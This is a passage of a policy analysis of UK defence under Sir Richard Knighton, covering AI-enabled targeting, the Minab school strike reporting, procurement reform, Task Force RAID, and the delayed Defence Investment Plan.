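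A higher volume of targets can have the same effect. If a headquarters handles ten times as many targets with the same lawyers and officers, each target gets a tenth as much of their attention. But if the software saves only clerical work, people might have just as much time to think about each target, or even more. Knighton's 900% figure would be much more informative if the ministry also published how long people spend reviewing each target and how often they reject the software's recommendation.

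The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a guide to the problems the web must solve, includes the design principle "Assume automation; prove trust". The principle calls for systems that can explain their results and keep audit trails that nobody can alter. These records would help an investigator establish who approved a strike and on what evidence, but they can't give the officer more time beforehand.

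Iain Overton, of the charity Action on Armed Violence, argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026) that outside checks are also weak, and criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and poor safeguards. Asgard's suppliers do include large commercial firms such as Oracle, BT and Deloitte, according to Computer Weekly, though buying software from companies is not by itself evidence of poor control. Computer Weekly also reports that a Lords committee urged the government to "proceed with caution" on military AI and autonomous weapons, and that the government replied that its approach was already cautious. In its investment plan, the government promises new policy frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use, but the ministry has yet to say what a person must check before a strike, so Parliament has little to hold it to.

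### The example of Iran

Knighton's most prominent current example of AI in war was the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. He told the London Tech Week audience that tools such as Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, had been "central" to US planning and had let US forces identify and attack targets faster than a human-centred approach might have. Public reports support the general point about scale. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) cites reporting that AI-enabled systems helped US forces to identify, locate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners prepare targets in advance.

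Knighton did not mention Minab, where an American strike killed about 120 children at a school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The software is the Maven Smart System, the American company Palantir's targeting system. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that some personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, "relied too much" on Maven's AI.

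The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, the model played in that strike. American forces used AI to speed up the campaign, and officials have told reporters that staff trusted it too much. Nobody has established publicly that AI selected the school, or that slower human targeting would have spared it. Old intelligence has led people to bomb the wrong building many times without AI.

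The reports still weaken Knighton's claim that AI can remove many of the cognitive biases in human decisions. Trusting a machine's answer too readily is itself a well-known bias, and a person who approves a strike this way is accountable for it without having exercised much control. Bloomberg also reported that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to reject a target. This is a sensible use of AI that Knighton's case for speed largely leaves out.

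In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced the AI system Maven in its earlier campaign in Somalia, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The timing does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. Britain would have trouble making the same comparison for its own targeting web. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm, and without such records the ministry could not tell whether faster targeting was killing more civilians or fewer.

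## How does he want the forces to innovate faster, and what has been delivered?

Knighton blames the slow pace of innovation on how the Ministry of Defence has bought equipment for a generation. In *Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton speech at DSEI* (2025), his first major speech as Chief of the Defence Staff, he told the London arms fair that 25 years of efficiency drives had made the system leaner but added more and more assurance and process. "We have prioritised cost and perfection over time," he said, through firm-price contracts and a transactional relationship with suppliers. A firm price protects the taxpayer when both sides know what the supplier will deliver. It works badly for a drone if engineers have to change the design every few weeks, because each change can require another negotiation.

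He wanted the ministry to open up its systems and architectures, the technical rules by which parts connect, so that a new firm's software could work with an established firm's aircraft. His model was the StormShroud jamming drone, on which old and new firms had worked together. He accepted that this might be uncomfortable for the "primes", the large contractors that run whole programmes. He also wanted simpler approvals and contracts that give firms a problem to solve instead of a detailed specification. He thought the people who use the equipment should work directly with the engineers, as he had seen them do in a Ukrainian factory the week before.

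Knighton also said that successful firms had to make money. Britain could not rely on "the venture capital fairy", he said, if young companies had no way to make bigger profits. He was surprised that shareholders were not already investing in new capacity and products, given the planned rise in European defence spending.

Knighton admitted that he had spoken at the same fair in 2019 on much the same themes, and that cynics might ask what he had done about them since. He replied that the world had changed remarkably fast in those six years, which explains why the problem had become more urgent but not what he had done about it. In June 2026 he told a similar story about a conference delegate who had heard speakers call for quick action four years in a row.

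### Faster buying

Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, is responsible for most of these changes. He also controls innovation funding, including the budget of UK Defence Innovation, a new body that buys commercial technology. Knighton told the DSEI audience that putting research, development and delivery under one person was a remarkable opportunity, but that Britain would miss it unless warfighters were central to the process. UK Defence Innovation's minimum budget of £400 million a year is only about 0.5 per cent of planned defence spending. It can pay for trials and early purchases, but small firms will earn the larger profits Knighton wants for them only if the Ministry of Defence then buys their products in quantity from its main equipment budgets.

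Pearce described his progress to MPs in July 2026 (Public Accounts Committee, *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026). He was trying to cut the time for big programmes from four years to two, bring upgrades down to months, and buy most other things in weeks. About 70% of the procurements started in the previous year used one of his faster commercial routes. His best evidence came from Commercial X, a team that buys digital products worth less than £50 million outside the normal rules. It had completed hundreds of purchases, and he thought they took four to six months on average. He was considering raising the £50 million limit to £100 million.

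These figures are encouraging for software but are little evidence of progress on warships and aircraft, for which Pearce gave a target but no result. The starting points also differ. The review gave an average of 6.5 years for large contracts, while Pearce started from four years for big programmes. Forces News' *Change needed, but progress being made to procure kit for Armed Forces* reports an aim of cutting major programme times by two thirds, but going from four years to two is a cut of half. Until the ministry publishes one measure and uses it every year, it could report an improvement just by changing what it counts.

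Some projects have moved quickly. The air marshal responsible for developing the force told the same MPs that the Royal Navy had received minehunting equipment for the Strait of Hormuz within weeks. The investment plan added £50 million over 12 months for Project Rapstone, through which the Army buys small drones for soldiers to train with. Newer companies are winning work too. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) announced a multi-million-pound deal in November for AI-enabled software across the UK Commando Force. In December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies.

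### Planning for AI that changes every six months

In June 2026 Knighton told London Tech Week that the forces must revise their assumptions about AI's capabilities every six months. He said that keeping pace with the best models would give them a clear advantage, and warned that "we'll lose" otherwise.

He supported this with two measures of progress. One was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best models' scores on it had risen from about 9% at its release in January 2025 to almost 60% the day before he spoke. The other was the "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete by itself, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Knighton said the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every four or five months.

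At that rate, the tasks become 2.3 to 2.8 times as long in six months. Over two years, the time the review allows for reaching a first contract on a major platform, they become 28 to 64 times as long. The trend may not last, and neither measure tests military work directly. But even a much slower trend would make it unwise to lock in a warship's AI when ordering the hull. This is a good reason to use the open architectures Knighton had recommended at DSEI, which let the Navy replace the software and keep the ship.

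Frequent replacement makes testing harder because a new model may fail in ways the old one did not. The forces would have to repeat their tests twice a year or accept less assurance that each model works. Knighton did not explain how they would manage this.

He also expected AI to speed up equipment development. His example was the Whittle Laboratory in Cambridge, where Professor Rob Miller is building a "self-driving" laboratory that will use AI and robots to design, make and test new engine technology. Engines usually take many years to develop, so success there would help with the expensive equipment in Knighton's high-low mix as well as the cheap equipment.

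### "Perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters"

Knighton was less comfortable with AI progress than his call for speed suggests. He said he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and secretly rather hoped that exponential growth would reach its limits, as some people expect. He did not say which danger troubled him. But he argued that today's models could transform warfare even if progress stopped.

He worried more openly about adversaries, who he said would not hesitate to use AI illegally and unethically. He argued that Western countries should restrict who can use their most capable models, and should keep their lead in building them.

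Knighton's fears and his case for faster adoption are compatible if the worst outcome is losing a war to a country with better AI. On that view, he might prefer slower progress but can't choose it, so Britain has to use existing AI before its enemies do. The argument is much weaker if the main danger comes from powerful systems that no government can reliably control. Faster adoption would then increase the danger and give rivals another reason to hurry. Restricting access might slow those rivals down, but it would not affect models they build themselves. Knighton proposed no way to enforce the restriction and no agreement with other powers. The models he named were American, so much of the decision about access would be outside Britain's control.

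He also wanted to "reframe" the balance between risk and opportunity so that the forces would take greater risks where they had more to gain. That is sensible for a tool that sorts intelligence reports, because analysts can check its work and turn it off, but it is a poor rule for a weapon, because a large possible gain doesn't make a serious mistake easier to reverse. Knighton kept the existing policy that a human must be accountable for lethal force, but did not say how much extra risk he would accept in each kind of project.

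### Task Force RAID

In the speech, Knighton announced the Rapid AI Delivery Task Force, or Task Force RAID, which reports directly to him. He was determined that it should not be "another piece of window dressing". It can recruit outside the standard process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. He limited it to four projects.

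The first project uses AI to combine far more intelligence than analysts can process by hand. Another is building a picture of the electromagnetic environment to help a commander see who is transmitting or jamming and respond. A third automates operational planning, starting at the Permanent Joint Headquarters with several AI agents working together. Knighton said military headquarters had "ballooned" over the past 20 to 30 years, and he wanted technology to do the planning with people's help, the reverse of how it works now.

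The last project is for swarms of AI-enabled drones, meant to give the forces numbers their present structure cannot provide. Knighton suggested that only the swarms were a difficult technical problem. He said the technology for the other projects already existed, but defence was still not using it. This admission supports his view that process has been a bigger obstacle than a lack of technology.

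The one early result he reported was that the task force had sped up the delivery of AI models for underwater detection, and had done so much faster than expected. He gave no dates or measure of performance, perhaps partly for secrecy. He also gave no budget, so it is hard to tell how much the freedom to spend is worth. He had spoken of delivering the four projects "in the next few months", which he acknowledged would be a challenge, but it is unclear what they have produced since.

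Knighton also promised an advisory group of technical, ethical and operational experts, set up with the support of Jade Leung, the Prime Minister's AI adviser. He said it would help embed the task force's approach as defence uses more AI. He mentioned no power to delay or stop a project, so it sounds more like a source of advice than a check on the task force.

He accepted that the task force would not be enough on its own. The ministry's leaders sent all staff a memo on AI adoption that day, and he promised a "refreshed strategic approach to AI" later in 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry had published it by early December. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This concerns office work, not weapons, but without central records the ministry will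 struggle to find out how much its staff use AI for policy documents or how often they miss the AI's mistakes.

### Twenty-five recommendations out of 62

A week after the AI speech, Knighton told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that 19 of the review's 62 recommendations had been due by the end of May, and that the ministry had delivered 17 of those. It had also delivered eight that had no due date and parts of eight more. He called this "good, steady progress".

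The ministry had therefore met 89% of its deadlines and completed 40% of all the recommendations. The 89% figure is a fair measure of punctuality, but it excludes recommendations without a deadline. Knighton did not name the recommendations in any of his groups or say how the ministry decides that one is complete. Ministers and the four most senior leaders, including Knighton, are each responsible for particular recommendations, and a secretariat inside the ministry tracks progress.

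General Barrons, one of the three reviewers, gave a different account of the same year. He told the Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) that almost nothing that cost money had happened unless it was already in the programme. Both accounts can be true, because the ministry could set up new offices and procedures cheaply while it waited for money to buy equipment. Knighton also mentioned 4,000 contracts, but he counted from summer 2024, almost a year before the review came out, and did not say how many were for new technology.

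### An investment plan nine months late

Knighton told the Lords that the most significant issue was the Defence Investment Plan, which the government had promised for autumn 2025 and published on 30 June 2026. According to Barrons, officials knew by August 2025 that the plan was about £24 billion short over four years. He said that, three times a week until the announcement, they went back over whether to find more money or cut the review. Knighton said he had probably spent hundreds of hours on the plan since taking office.

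Defence Secretary John Healey resigned in June over a funding offer that, in Robertson's account of press leaks, contained only £10 billion of new money. Healey wrote to the Prime Minister that defence spending would reach just 2.68% of GDP by 2030, not the 3% he had aimed for, and that the settlement would cut operational capability. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, also resigned.

Days later, Robertson asked Knighton whether he agreed with Healey. Knighton left the total to ministers but warned about day-to-day funding, which pays for fuel, training and operations. Twenty years ago the budget was split about 80:20 between day-to-day spending and investment in equipment and buildings. It is now 60:40, and was then projected to reach 50:50 by the early 2030s. Aviation fuel cost 88% more than a year earlier. Without more day-to-day money, he said, "we will have to dial back our activities".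 That would also have damaged his own programme, because soldiers and pilots need exercises to learn how to use new drones and software.

The final settlement partly met this concern. The ministry's most senior civil servant, Jeremy Pocklington, told the Public Accounts Committee that he thought most of the extra money was for day-to-day spending, and that the Treasury had made further changes in that area in the last weeks of negotiation. He didn't say how many exercises the money would save.

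The Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026) called the result a landmark investment. Pocklington said the £15 billion was "spending power" and that the additional cash was £11.6 billion. The Morning Star's *Starmer chooses warfare over welfare as his outgoing legacy* (2026) credited Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, with winning £1.5 billion of it in two weeks. If so, the £10 billion in the leaks was probably a cash figure, and comparing it with £15 billion would exaggerate what Jarvis achieved. Spending was now due to reach 2.7% of GDP, almost exactly the share over which Healey had resigned. Alencar's *Starmer stumps up half the amount demanded by defence chiefs* (2026) put the sum at half of what the military had wanted, and Barrons said the government had found about half of the £28 billion needed.

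### The reviewers and the MPs

Robertson and Barrons, who had taken no part in writing the plan, gave their verdict a week after it was published. They recognised their review in it. Barrons called it "way better" than earlier equipment plans and praised its moves towards a navy and army that mix crewed and uncrewed systems, but said it "does not do enough quick enough, by a long way". The review aimed to give Britain a minimum force by about 2035, while ministers were now saying that Russia could attack NATO by 2030.

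Alex Baker, an MP, objected that the reviewers had called their plan costed and affordable. Barrons answered that it was, over ten years, but that the threat had since moved closer. The reviewers wrote in 2025 that the government might need to accelerate the plan, which supports his answer. But they also accepted a budget they now consider much too small, and Barrons acknowledged that their terms of reference had not let them argue for more.

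Barrons would have moved faster on the targeting web and on expendable drones. He also thought the delay had driven away the small firms that Knighton wanted to attract. Some had expected orders after reading the review, he said, but then learned that a sale might be four years off, so they closed or found money in America or Germany. His example, Reaction Engines, was a poor one because it went into administration in October 2024, months before the review was published. His general point is still persuasive, and it helps to answer Knighton's puzzle about shareholders, because investors had little reason to pay for a factory when the government could not tell them what it would buy.

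Another MP, Lincoln Jopp, asked whether Knighton's need to keep ships at sea and aircraft flying had taken money from transformation. Barrons did not blame Knighton and said the forces needed both readiness and transformation, since a targeting web is useless without ammunition. The two still conflict in Knighton's job, and when he had to name his greatest concern in June, he chose readiness.

The Public Accounts Committee focused on whether the plan was affordable. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, described it as a costed programme for four years with a "wish list" for the next six. He pointed out that £6.8 billion of the new money would come from other departments and that the government had put off explaining another £4.7 billion until the Budget. Pocklington replied that he had permission to spend the whole settlement, wherever the Treasury found the money.

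The plan also assumes £10.7 billion of efficiency savings over four years, almost as much as the additional cash. Pocklington put this at about 5% of the ministry's £298 billion budget, but it is 3.6%. Clive Betts, a member of the committee, noted that the ministry did not have a great record of delivering such savings. If it falls short again, it will have to cut or delay something, and programmes without signed contracts are the easiest to delay.

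The plan gives detailed sums for only four years. Pocklington defended the lack of detail after 2030 by saying he did not know what drones Britain should buy in five years' time, which fits Knighton's view that assumptions about AI expire every six months. But companies can cope with an uncertain design if they are confident the ministry will keep buying drones of some kind. A firm ten-year sum for uncrewed systems, with no models named, would have given them that confidence and let the ministry choose the models later.

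### Since the change of government

Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as Prime Minister by the autumn, and Healey returned as Chancellor. In *Wes Streeting addresses conference for the first time as Defence Secretary*, Streeting (2026) spoke to the Labour conference in September about stronger defences, support for Ukraine and jobs from buying British. Streeting was the third Defence Secretary Knighton had served under in 13 months.

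The new government kept the investment plan. Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026) reports that Healey covered the plan's missing £4.7 billion with money from other departments in his October Budget. Tan Dhesi, chair of the Commons Defence Committee, welcomed this in the committee's *Budget* (2026), but said that key decisions had "lamentably been delayed".

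Two days before the Budget, Jones (2026) reported in *Budget to set path to 3 per cent defence spend by 2030* that Burnham had promised the Chancellor would set out the route to higher defence spending that week. Reaching 3% of GDP would take an extra £17.3 billion in 2029–30 alone, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster. Healey confirmed the aim of 3% by 2030, as MercoPress' *UK Government aims to spend 3% of GDP on defense by 2030* (2026) reports, but deferred the route until the 2027 spending review. Knighton told the Lords in June that he needed "a clear path" to 3.5% to plan, and he will have to wait at least until that review.
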